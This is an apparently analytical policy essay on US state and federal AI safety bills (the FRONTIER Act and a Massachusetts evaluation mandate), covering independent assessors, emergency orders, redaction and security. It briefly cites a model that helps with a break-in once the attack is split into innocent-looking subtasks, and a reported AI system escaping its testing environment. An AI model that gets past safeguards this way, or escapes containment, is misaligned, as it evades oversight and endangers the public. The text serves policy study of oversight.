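The IVO judges whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as having safeguards good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is.

One way to apply this is to multiply the size of each possible harm by its probability. Suppose Cedar's model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits over a year, and the IVO sees a 1% chance that it will cause a cyberattack costing $100 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion, far less than the benefits, so the model passes. If the IVO puts the chance at 25%, the expected loss is $25 billion and the model fails.

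Nobody can measure such a probability well, because a model of this kind has no long accident record and its abilities may change with the next update. One competent IVO might estimate 1% and another 25%, and neither could prove the other wrong. The estimate of benefits is also uncertain, and the bill doesn't specify who should make it or whether profits count as benefits.

Comparing totals also lets a developer leave out cheap safeguards. Suppose Cedar could halve the 1% risk by spending $10 million on better monitoring, which would prevent an expected $500 million in damage. The model already passes without the monitoring, so the IVO would have no ground to call it necessary. Cedar would find that omission hard to defend under a standard of reasonable care, which SB 1047 used. The definition also permits more danger from a more useful model. People treat cars and medicines the same way,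 though a driver accepts the risk in a way that the victims of an AI-assisted attack would not.

Despite these faults, the standard calls for a real assessment of adequacy, which the Illinois audit does not. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for assessments, which could make it easier to compare estimates from different IVOs.

### An assessment at Cedar

Cedar must give its IVO the unredacted records and access to the staff and systems it reasonably needs. The IVO decides how often to report, but it must do so at least every six months, and more often if the nature, severity or development of the risks requires it.

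On 1 March the IVO sends a report to Cedar and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Cedar cannot withhold bad findings. The IVO has found that the model refuses to plan a break-in but will help if the user divides the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks. It recommends that Cedar monitor whole conversations, not just single requests.

Cedar has 14 days, until 15 March, to describe in writing what it has done or will do about this. The IVO then has 7 days, until 22 March, to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By 31 March, 30 days after receiving the report, Cedar must send the Under Secretary its framework, a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report by that date.

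In May Cedar updates the model so that it can work alone for several days. On 10 May the IVO concludes that the fix it accepted in March no longer works, so it must submit a supplemental report by 17 May. Cedar then has 7 days to respond, and the IVO has another 7 to give its opinion. The Under Secretary must receive the response and the opinion within 21 days after Cedar receives the report. The Under Secretary could also have ordered an extra assessment when Cedar changed the model, or after an incident, without waiting for the IVO.

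Cedar doesn't need the IVO's approval to release a model, so it could have released the May update before the IVO discovered the problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed requiring tests before release in a June essay that the California committee quotes. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government could block the release of any that failed. His scheme would cover Alder as well as Cedar.

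The bill is also vague about what happens if Cedar reads the March report and declines to fix anything. Cedar would face a fine of up to $1 million a day if it had no IVO, denied its IVO access or failed to respond to the IVO's report. A single violation lasting a year could therefore cost $365 million, far more than the $1 million that Illinois can impose for a first violation. But a developer that openly refuses a fix has still met its duty to respond. The Under Secretary has not yet written the rules that must set out when a corrective action becomes mandatory, and the IVO's influence depends heavily on them.

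### Emergency orders

If the IVO decides that Cedar's safeguards are so poor that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use.

The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the danger, normally after warning the developer and giving it a chance to fix the problem. In an urgent case, the Secretary can skip the warning. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. Cedar has 10 days to request a hearing, where the Secretary must show enough evidence to justify the order. The Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by finding that the danger still exists.

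A federal court can overturn a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but courts generally cannot review a provisional order unless a final one follows. Anyone who breaks an order risks a fine of up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison if they do so wilfully.

This is the strongest consequence in any of the American texts, and it also applies to Alder and Birch, although their danger would probably be harder to spot in time. Cedar has an IVO that looks for such risks and must report them. For Alder, the Secretary would depend on an incident report, a tip from the public or the government's own tests.

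The bill would make this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from improvised orders, but if the Secretary refused to act, no other federal official could act on that ground. The bill defines "imminent" only as "present or impending", which leaves the Secretary a lot of discretion over whether to act.

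### The IVO's immunity

If Cedar's model causes a disaster after the IVO has approved its safeguards, victims can sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's "willful misconduct", which they must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the Act and the Under Secretary's rules has not committed such misconduct as a matter of law. A business that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO, however careless the assessment was.

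Without some protection there might be no IVOs, because a testing firm with a few hundred staff could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might not find an insurer that would. The immunity also doesn't shield the developer from lawsuits, whereas the early version of SB 813 would have.

Still, the protection seems broader than necessary. Congress could have capped an IVO's liability or protected it only when it took reasonable care. The bill forbids knowing misrepresentations by an IVO but, unlike SB 1047, sets no fine for them. The threat of losing its licence is therefore almost the only incentive for an IVO to be careful.

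### Company size and risk

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) calls the bill a "risk-based framework" and says its tiers follow "the size of a frontier AI developer". Both descriptions are partly right.

A company's size determines whether it needs an outside assessor, whether that assessor judges adequacy or only compliance, and whether the assessor must hold a licence. Alder would not gain any of these duties even if its model became ten times as dangerous. For companies in the top tier, much of the remaining oversight depends on the model's risk. The proposal has three provisions that the Illinois law lacks: the IVO reports more often as the danger grows, a new ability can prompt a supplemental report, and an incident can lead the Under Secretary to order another assessment.

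The IVO's access might also grow with risk, since it can ask for whatever is reasonably necessary and a more dangerous model should justify broader requests. The IVO's independence stays the same whatever the risk. Emergency orders depend only on danger, and they apply only when the danger is extreme.

Starting with the largest companies is defensible because they usually build the most capable models, can afford the assessments and have the most users. Qualified assessors are also scarce, so it makes sense to send them first where they will probably find the most danger. But a law could reserve them for dangerous models more directly, for instance by requiring an IVO for any developer whose model shows serious hacking ability in a government test.

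### Support and criticism

The sponsors mostly argue that the bill is narrow and practical. Obernolte stresses that it focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models, and Trahan stresses that it gives them a single national standard. Congresswoman Erin Houchin mentioned an advanced system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that same week, and argued that such incidents should not stay secret. Congressman Suhas Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and said the bill was imperfect but could pass. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that a month later Subramanyam wanted to strengthen the bill by adding rules on containing AI systems, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

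OpenAI, which would very likely be in the top tier, has endorsed the bill. The endorsement helps the bill politically because it makes it harder to claim that the duties are unworkable. It is weaker evidence that the duties would make models safer, since the large developers also want a federal law to replace state laws.

The office that would run the scheme is a serious weakness. The bill creates the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in a single line of its definitions. Within 180 days this official would have to write the rules for frameworks, IVO licences and changes to models, then review every incident report from developers and decide which verifiers are competent. The bill provides no budget or special hiring powers, and the fees it collects from developers cover only the cost of registering them. The June draft had authorised money for the office, and Congress could still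 supply it separately.

The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary and alone decides on emergency orders. An administration that disliked regulation could therefore leave the scheme dormant, without repealing anything, by licensing few IVOs and ordering no extra assessments.

### Pre-emption of state audits

The FRONTIER Act would pre-empt some state laws by stopping states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosures about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The Act would presumably also pre-empt New York's S10373, which would require accredited verifiers. California's SB 813 should mostly survive because it imposes no duty on developers.

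The exchange looks good for both public safety and a company like Cedar. The company would have one federal audit and an IVO in place of several state audits, and could face much larger fines. State attorneys general could choose to receive developers' reports and could themselves sue developers. Trahan's office had defended joint enforcement in the June draft by saying it would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure".

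The ban protects every developer of AI models, including smaller companies that the federal bill does not require to have an audit. Illinois could not lower its revenue threshold to cover Alder, and no state could require an adequacy assessment of Birch. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI, but they could not fill gaps in the federal tiers.

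The bill might create another gap because it does not delay pre-emption, while the duties to publish a framework and have it audited begin a year after enactment. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California might have to stop enforcing its framework rules that day, but developers would not need a federal framework until March 2028. California could argue that duties already in force are not "new", but the sponsors' summary suggests otherwise, and a court would have to decide.

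The June draft would have displaced a wider range of state laws, including a California requirement to publish summaries of training data. But its pre-emption would have ended after three years, which Trahan's office said would force Congress "to remain engaged". The FRONTIER Act dropped that limit, so states would have no set date when they could act again, even if the federal office failed to license any IVOs.

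### Where the bill stands

The House sent the bill, H.R. 9925, to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action in early September, although Subramanyam had hoped a committee would amend and vote on it that month. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

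Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus in Congress in September and reported that President Trump still opposed regulation. Two weeks later he signed the voluntary accord on outside auditors, which left open whether to pass a law. When California enacted SB 813 that month, McNerney called Washington "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks.

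The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the Democrats' success in the November elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

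## The Massachusetts proposal for model evaluations every 120 days, 2026

On 24 July 2026, a day after the FRONTIER Act was introduced in Washington, the Massachusetts Senate passed a bill that would require large frontier developers to bring in outside evaluators at least every 120 days. No American state requires this yet. The evaluators would judge for themselves how dangerous a developer's models are, which the Illinois auditor does not have to do. The Massachusetts House has not agreed to the requirement, and the bill lapses unless the two chambers agree on a text by 5 January 2027.

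### An amendment to a borrowing bill

The evaluations are a small part of a $575.4 million borrowing package that senators approved, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The bill also covers duplexes, electric bicycles and happy hours. The version that went to the floor, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3178*, already had a chapter on frontier AI that closely followed California's SB 53, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. The chapter did not require any outside assessment.

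Senator Rush's amendment, *Senate No. 3224* (Massachusetts Senate, 2026), added the 120-day evaluations, a regular public risk report and an annual compliance audit. The Senate then reprinted the whole bill with its amendments as S.3228, according to the legislature's page for *Amendment S.3228* (Massachusetts Senate, 2026). *Senate Economic Development Bond Bill Summary* (2026), by the regional planning council MAPC, places the AI chapter in Section 164 of S.3228 and attributes the risk reports and the audit to Rush. The summary does not mention the evaluations, but *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the bill the Senate passed includes them.

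### What the evaluator would examine

A large frontier developer would have to publish a report at least every 180 days on the catastrophic risks from its released models and from any materially more capable models it uses internally. The report would describe the dangers the developer tracks, its safeguards and the remaining risk. It would have to give enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion.

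An outside evaluator would examine the developer's models for each category of catastrophic risk. The bill does not list the categories, but its definition of catastrophic risk covers expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape human control. In each evaluation, the evaluator would have to:

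- assess each type of risk, taking into account what the models can do, how they might cause harm and how good the safeguards are;
- assess how far the models can automate AI research, and whether that makes a catastrophe more likely or the risks harder to monitor;
- judge whether the developer's latest risk report is complete and rigorous and its redactions are appropriate, and say where the evaluator disagrees with it;
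- describe the methods and information used, name the staff involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

If a developer's only evidence of low biological risk were a test of twenty multiple-choice questions, the evaluator would have to judge whether the test supports that conclusion, and would publish its judgment.

That makes the evaluation an adequacy assessment. Whether it is also a model evaluation would depend on the evaluator, because the bill does not explicitly require any tests. It only requires the developer to provide access to its most capable frontier models and give reasonable answers to relevant questions. The bill also sets no minimum time with a model and does not mention versions with the safeguards removed, both of which the European Code covers. An evaluator short of time could rely on the developer's own results.

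The access extends to unreleased models. An evaluator could therefore examine a powerful internal model months before customers see it, or one that the developer never plans to sell.

The evaluator, not the developer, publishes the public version of the report within 30 days of delivering the original. A developer can hire several specialists and divide the risks among them, as long as together they cover everything and each states what it did.

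### Independence, the annual audit and penalties

An evaluator must have no "financial, operational or management dependence" on the developer, which is also how the European Code defines independence. Before taking the job, it must certify this in writing to the developer and the Attorney General, listing its sources of funding and any other recent work for the company. The Attorney General would learn of a possible conflict before the work starts, whereas in Illinois the state learns of conflicts from the finished report.

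The developer would still choose its evaluator. It may pay market rates that do not depend on the result, but only if the Attorney General has not established another source of funding. Within a year of the law taking effect, the Attorney General would have to produce a plan that sets standards for evaluators, explores licensing them and supports new organisations entering the field. The plan would also provide government money or arrange pooled funding, if the legislature appropriates it. This funding could weaken the financial tie between developers and evaluators, which the Illinois law leaves in place.

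The separate annual audit is nearly the same as the one in Illinois. The auditor checks the developer's framework, its release reports and its internal controls, but not its risk reports, which the evaluator reviews. Auditors must meet the same independence rules as evaluators.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Attorney General can sue. The penalty clause covers developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make a prohibited statement, fail to report an incident or break their own framework. Rush's amendment created the duty to hire an evaluator but did not add a breach of that duty to the list. A developer that hired nobody would have no evaluation to link to and no audit report to publish, so it could argue that it had not withheld any document. A court might well reject that argument, but adding a few words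 to the bill would prevent it.

An unfavorable evaluation has no automatic consequence either. Ryan notes that the state could not use the findings to halt AI development. But the findings could help the Attorney General enforce the bill's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, for example if an evaluator explains why a developer's risk report is wrong.

### One year of reports and evaluations

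The developer must engage an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report, and in any case must have an evaluation at least once every 120 days. Suppose the bill takes effect in early January 2027 and Linden, a hypothetical developer, publishes its first risk report on 15 January, although it could wait until July. Linden then does everything else on the last permitted day. The table assumes that evaluators start work on the day Linden engages them and that the 120 days run from one start to the next. The bill does not specify this, but the Attorney General could do so by regulation.

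| Date in 2027 | Event | Reason for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | First risk report | Linden's choice |
| 14 February | First evaluation starts | 30 days after the report |
| 14 June | Second evaluation starts | 120 days after the first evaluation |
| 14 July | Second risk report | 180 days after the first report |
| 13 August | Third evaluation starts | 30 days after the report |
| 11 December | Fourth evaluation starts | 120 days after the third evaluation |

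The two reports trigger the February and August evaluations, and the 120-day limit requires the ones in June and December. If each evaluation takes six weeks, the June team finishes on 26 July, twelve days after Linden replaces the risk report the team reviewed at the start. Linden could avoid this overlap by holding the second evaluation in early May.

Together, the two rules would also let a company reduce outside scrutiny by reporting more often, which the drafters may not have intended. If Linden published a risk report every 120 days instead of every 180, the evaluation after each report would also satisfy the 120-day limit, and Linden would need about three evaluations a year instead of four.

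Suppose that on 20 September Linden releases a model that can break into a well-defended company network without help. Linden must publish a short report on the model that day, but the release doesn't trigger an evaluation. The next evaluation can start as late as 11 December, 82 days later, the same deadline as if Linden had released nothing. The August team might by chance have examined the model, if Linden had already trained it. Under the European Code, outside evaluators would normally have examined the model before its release.

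The evaluation schedule depends on the time elapsed and the publication of reports, which have their own fixed timetable, so neither a serious incident nor an alarming finding in August would bring the December evaluation forward. An evaluator could demand more material from a company with a more dangerous model, since access covers whatever is "reasonably necessary", but the evaluations would be no more frequent. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would have to report more often if the risks required it.

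### Whether a fixed interval makes sense

The best reason for a fixed interval is that outsiders can evaluate a model before anyone has shown that its risk has risen. Linden could not delay an evaluation by judging its own model safe, as the European Code's similar-safety exemption might allow. Regular evaluations also catch changes that don't come with a new model, such as connecting an old one to new tools or letting it reason for longer. An evaluator that knows its clients need evaluations several times a year can also hire permanent staff.

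A drawback of the 120-day schedule is that evaluators would spend time on models that have changed little. Linden might improve nothing for a year and still need four evaluations, while a more dangerous model at another company had to be evaluated later. By the fourth, the team might be tempted to copy most of its last report. A developer could also release a risky model just after an evaluation to get nearly four months without another.

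These objections are weaker if 120 days is the maximum gap between evaluations rather than the only rule for scheduling them. The bill could keep the limit, require an extra evaluation before a major release or after a serious incident, and allow a shorter review when the developer can show that little has changed. Brundage and colleagues propose roughly this combination. Evaluators would spend less time on stable models, and risk would determine more of their work.

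### Anthropic against OpenAI and Google

Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", Ryan reports. The company wants states to adopt stricter rules while there is no federal standard. Terms.Law (2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a ratchet, in which each state goes further than the last, from California through New York and Illinois to Massachusetts. Two safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, also back the AI provisions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project had called outside evaluation of risk the next step after the Illinois law. He said the group had written to the legislators negotiating the final text.

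OpenAI prefers "reverse federalism", its policy chief Chris Lehane's phrase for states converging on one standard without waiting for Congress, according to Terms.Law. In letters of 18 and 19 August, the company urged the negotiators and Senator Barry Finegold to copy Illinois, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). PYMNTS quotes its warning about "fragmented oversight" around the country. OpenAI later said it wanted the federal government to handle independent assessments.

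A developer could comply with both states' laws, so the worry about fragmentation, though reasonable in general, fits this bill poorly. The two annual audits are so alike that one firm could probably do both in a single visit. The evaluations would be additional, and the bill would mostly add cost and scrutiny. The complaint would be much stronger if ten states each required their own evaluations on their own dates, and the bill has no clause that would let an evaluation for another government count.

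OpenAI also argued that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the dangers that worry legislators. The bill does not require companies to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, but delays could still arise if the evaluators took up the time of the staff who prepare releases, or if the company chose to wait for the result. Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's state policy, told Ryan that the Illinois audit is like an annual car inspection, while the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. This comparison makes the Illinois audit sound more thorough than it is, because a car inspector examines the car itself, while the Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed its own rules.

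Google objected that there are no testing standards yet, so developers could not be sure what results would mean or whether they had complied. The bill's dates make this the strongest of the companies' arguments. The duty to have evaluations begins on 1 January 2027 or 180 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, but the Attorney General has a year to set standards for evaluators. A developer that waited until July to publish its first risk report would presumably need an evaluation by about the start of May, before the evaluator had a risk report to review.

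There may also be too few evaluators. If five companies qualified and followed Linden's calendar, they would need about twenty evaluations a year, each covering every category of catastrophic risk. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers are still learning about the job and its pitfalls. Trade groups made the same objection to the Illinois bill. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called their argument weak, first because the law gave developers and auditors until 2028. That answer does not apply to Massachusetts, which would give them almost no time. Moving the first evaluations to 2028 would address much of Google's objection while keeping the evaluations.

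OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have money at stake. OpenAI and Google would have to pay for the evaluations, and an outsider might publicly dispute their risk reports. OpenAI has also endorsed the FRONTIER Act, including its provision for licensed verifiers, so it seems to object less to outside assessment than to Massachusetts requiring it. Anthropic would face the same expense and risk, which makes its support more credible. But it presents itself as the careful developer, and a rule requiring its rivals to publish similar evidence would probably help it sell to cautious customers.

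### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The House passed its own economic development bill by 148 votes to 2 (Katzen, 2026, *Beacon Hill Roll Call*). The Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562* proposed frontier AI rules to the House, but the bill it passed contains none, according to Mendelsohn (2026) in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. On 30 July each chamber appointed three members to negotiate a common version. The senators include Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions.

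Massachusetts legislators used to finish most major business by 31 July of an election year. Healy (2026) explains in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* that new rules let them hold formal sessions on negotiated bills after that date, so the talks could run into the winter. Mendelsohn reports that the talks were still stuck on 3 December. Aaron Michlewitz, a House negotiator and chair of the House budget committee, said that lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills then in negotiation. His Senate counterpart, Michael Rodrigues, was optimistic.

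The negotiators could drop the AI chapter, keep only the rules modelled on SB 53, or replace the evaluations with the annual audit OpenAI asked for. Unfinished bills do not carry over to the next session, which begins on 6 January. Governor Maura Healey must also agree, and she left AI safeguards out of her original proposal. Because the bill authorises borrowing, she could veto the AI section and sign the rest, according to MAPC.

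## How the mandates deal with trade secrets and security

AI developers have good reasons for secrecy. Rivals would pay well for their training methods, and criminals or foreign governments could do harm with their model weights, test results or safeguard designs. The laws and bills therefore let developers impose conditions on outside assessors and redact published reports. They differ in how strict those conditions can be, how much developers can redact, and whether anyone checks these decisions.

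Outside checks matter more when a model is dangerous, because a missed problem could kill more people, but a leak would also do more damage. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. An attacker could learn from detailed test results which model helps with which step of an attack, and could use a description of the safeguards to get around them. Research secrets have already been stolen from at least two frontier companies, according to Brundage and colleagues, who think there have probably been more cases.

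Trade secrets and security need different protections, but most of the legal texts list them together. If an auditor leaks a training method, the developer loses money and can sue. If someone leaks the weights of a model that can help make a pathogen, the harm falls on the public, and courts can't recover the copies. A model's danger is therefore a good reason to tighten security but a weak reason to allow more commercial secrecy.

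### Whether access should narrow as danger rises

One argument is that developers should admit fewer outside teams as their models become more dangerous. Suppose each team has a 1% chance of leaking what it sees. With ten teams, the chance of a leak is almost 10%, yet the tenth team will probably find little that the other nine missed. Ten teams may still be worthwhile for a fairly harmless model, because a leak would do little harm. But if a model could guide a novice to a pathogen, one leak of its weights might cause the disaster that the teams came to prevent.

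Outside teams may also be easier to steal from than the developer. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* calls for signatories to protect their models against threats including groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. It calls for only "appropriate" information security from outside evaluators. An assessor with several clients holds secrets from all of them, which makes it a more attractive target.

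This is a strong reason to keep the weights away from most people, but it doesn't justify shallow assessments. A legislature can decide separately how many outsiders take part, how deeply they test and how much they publish. For a low-risk model, thirty teams might get ordinary customer access and publish whatever they find. For a dangerous one, four people who have passed background checks might test it more thoroughly on the developer's premises, with its safeguards off, then report everything to the government and publish only their conclusions.

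After a model's release, the Code lets a developer vary the number of outside evaluators, the criteria for choosing them and the security measures between the ordinary version of the model and the version with the fewest safeguards. For example, a developer could give thirty teams access to the ordinary version and three teams access to the other, and require those three to work on its premises or on hardware it supplies. The Code also calls for background checks on contractors who might gain access to the weights of an unreleased model.

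Other industries have practical methods for protecting confidential information. Brundage and colleagues note that companies negotiating a merger use "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could similarly divide the work so that nobody sees everything, or use laptops that the developer monitors. A newer method is the secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can run the evaluators' tests on a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

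Good security can make an assessment more reliable as well as safer if it also hides the tests from the developer, because a developer that knows the questions can train its next model to pass them.

Some conflict between scrutiny and secrecy remains. If only four people examine a model, they may share a blind spot, and the public has to trust them without seeing their evidence. The most demanding audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would give several independently selected teams full access, because a single team might be fooled or corrupted. At that level, greater confidence requires both more people and deeper access, which increases the risk of a leak.

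Still, the argument from danger mostly supports smaller teams, better security and less detailed publication. It would support shallower access only if the developer and the assessor could find no secure way to work. The argument is also weak for a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. The Code drops its security requirements for such a model, so its developer can hardly cite theft as a reason to keep evaluators away.

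### What assessors can conclude from each level of access

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Assessments at the higher levels require more access from the developer, and they support broader conclusions with fewer assumptions about the company's honesty.

| Level | A conclusion it could support | What the auditors would probably catch | What they could miss | Rough cost |
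|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Dangers that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skilled questioning to draw out; practices that differ from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | The company's own test results hold up when auditors repeat them, and it followed its release procedure | Careless work; a selection of only the favourable results | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
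| AAL-3 | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | The company is keeping to a limit on computing power, even if it is trying to cheat | Deliberate deception, such as hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; hardware that someone tampered with before delivery | Several million dollars a year |

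The cost figures are loose estimates, as Brundage and colleagues stress.

If a developer promises to ask its model twenty multiple-choice questions about biology, an AAL-1 team can ask the model harder questions through an ordinary connection, with the filters on or off, but it mostly has to accept the company's account of its own tests. An AAL-2 team can repeat some of those tests, read the logs and interview the staff who approved the release, so it could discover that the company ran the test five times and reported the best result. An AAL-3 team can also look inside the model and investigate any concern that comes up, including a second model that the company never mentioned.

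Brundage and colleagues want auditors' access to be proportional to the risk that a company's systems seem to pose before the audit and to the confidence that people need in the result. They favour cheaper levels of access for milder risks, and higher levels for severe risks or where a company would gain a lot by cutting corners. They acknowledge that deeper access exposes more information and therefore needs better security.

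None of the laws or bills specifies a level of assurance. The European Code's evaluators work at roughly AAL-1. The Illinois auditor gets unredacted documents, as an AAL-2 auditor would, but has no clear right to use the model or interview staff, and so could struggle to confirm the company's test results. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifier, the IVO, has broad enough rights to reach AAL-2 and, because its work is continuous, perhaps parts of AAL-3, but it could also meet the legal standard with a lighter review. A law could at least require every report to state its level, so that readers don't mistake a short, limited review for an inspection of the whole company.

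### Who sees what

The table compares access, security conditions and disclosure. The Massachusetts and FRONTIER Act rows describe bills, and the European Commission's row covers its own power to evaluate models.

| Regime | What the assessor may see | Security conditions | What the public sees | What the government sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No mandatory assessor | A matter for private contracts | The developer's framework and release reports, with redactions | The same, plus confidential summaries of risks from internal use |
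| Illinois auditor | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | Security protocols, including on-site review and limits on notes and copying | A summary and a redacted report | The redacted report |
| Massachusetts evaluator | The same materials, plus the most capable models and answers to questions | The same kinds of protocol, if reasonable | A redacted report | The redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act auditor | Materials, records, staff and systems | The same kinds of protocol as in Illinois | A summary and a redacted report | The redacted report, and possibly the full one |
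| FRONTIER Act IVO | Materials, records, staff and systems | Reasonable, "narrowly tailored" protocols | A summary and a redacted report | The full report |
| European Code evaluators, before release | The model, including versions with few safeguards where appropriate | Information security and a promise to protect commercial secrets | At most a summary of the developer's own report | The developer's full report |
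| European Commission | Whatever the developer's staff can reach, including weights | The AI Act's confidentiality rule | What the Commission chooses to disclose | Everything the Commission obtains |

**Redactions in California and Illinois.** *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that the Illinois law closely tracks California's. Their redaction clauses are nearly identical. A developer may remove what is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must keep the original for five years. It must also describe what kind of material it removed and why, but only as far as the reason for secrecy permits, so it could give a very thin explanation and argue that a better one would reveal the secret.

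California gives nobody the job of comparing the redacted documents with the unredacted ones. In Illinois the auditor can do so, because she sees the unredacted documents and audits compliance with the redaction clause, among other rules. She could report that a developer had blacked out an embarrassing test result and called it a trade secret. But the developer redacts the auditor's report after she finishes it, and no outsider has the job of checking those redactions.

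The Illinois General Assembly also exempted unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests. But the Act gives the state only the redacted report, even on request. The drafters may have expected the Attorney General to obtain the unredacted report during an investigation.

The Massachusetts Senate text (2026) more explicitly requires the evaluator to judge whether the redactions in the developer's risk report are appropriate and how much they matter. A reader who cannot see a redacted passage can still learn that an independent expert thought it should have stayed in.

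The evaluator's report may contain only the redactions that the chapter permits, but the amendment doesn't specify who decides if the evaluator and the developer disagree about them. It also doesn't require the full evaluation to be sent to the Attorney General, so state officials would normally read the same version as everyone else. This gap is strange because the bill otherwise has the strongest evaluation rules of any state.

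The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets different rules for the conditions a developer may place on its two kinds of assessor, annual auditors and IVOs. A developer may make the annual auditor work on its premises and may restrict her from taking notes, copying documents or keeping them. The bill doesn't require these restrictions to be reasonable. Conditions on an IVO must be reasonable and narrowly tailored, and the IVO must describe any material limit on its work in its report.

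The IVO clause lets developers protect trade secrets and confidential business information, but unlike the auditor clause, it doesn't mention cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers could probably still protect model weights, which are usually trade secrets. A description of how to get around a safeguard is harder to call a trade secret, although leaking it may be more dangerous than leaking the weights.

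The bill's rules on government access to the auditor's report are inconsistent. One clause gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and the Attorney General the redacted version on request. Another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The auditor's report is such a publication, so the Under Secretary would probably receive all of it, but Congress should resolve the inconsistency before passing the bill.

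The Under Secretary receives the full version of an IVO's report directly from the IVO, and the Attorney General can request it. The developer may redact the public copy only as far as reasonably necessary. If the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks the developer has removed too much, the Under Secretary must review the redaction within 30 days and may privately read the original. A developer that redacts too much can be fined. Journalists, researchers and the IVO cannot ask for a review, and the procedure does not cover redactions to the annual auditor's report.

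The bill also exempts everything that the Under Secretary receives under the IVO rules from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law on access to government records. The exemption covers harmless summaries as well as instructions for defeating a filter, and it has no end date. Keeping full reports confidential makes sense, because developers and IVOs would otherwise write less frankly. But the exemption leaves the public dependent on officials to challenge excessive redactions, and an administration close to the developers might not do so.

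Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it. They may still issue warnings and share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it.

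Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets authorities request only data that is "strictly necessary". A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this favours secrecy, because regulators face a high, undefined standard while companies can claim a trade secret with little evidence. The criticism is only partly convincing, because Article 78 gives a developer no right to refuse a request by calling something a trade secret. But a developer could dispute whether the Commission strictly needs its model weights, and that might delay an urgent evaluation.

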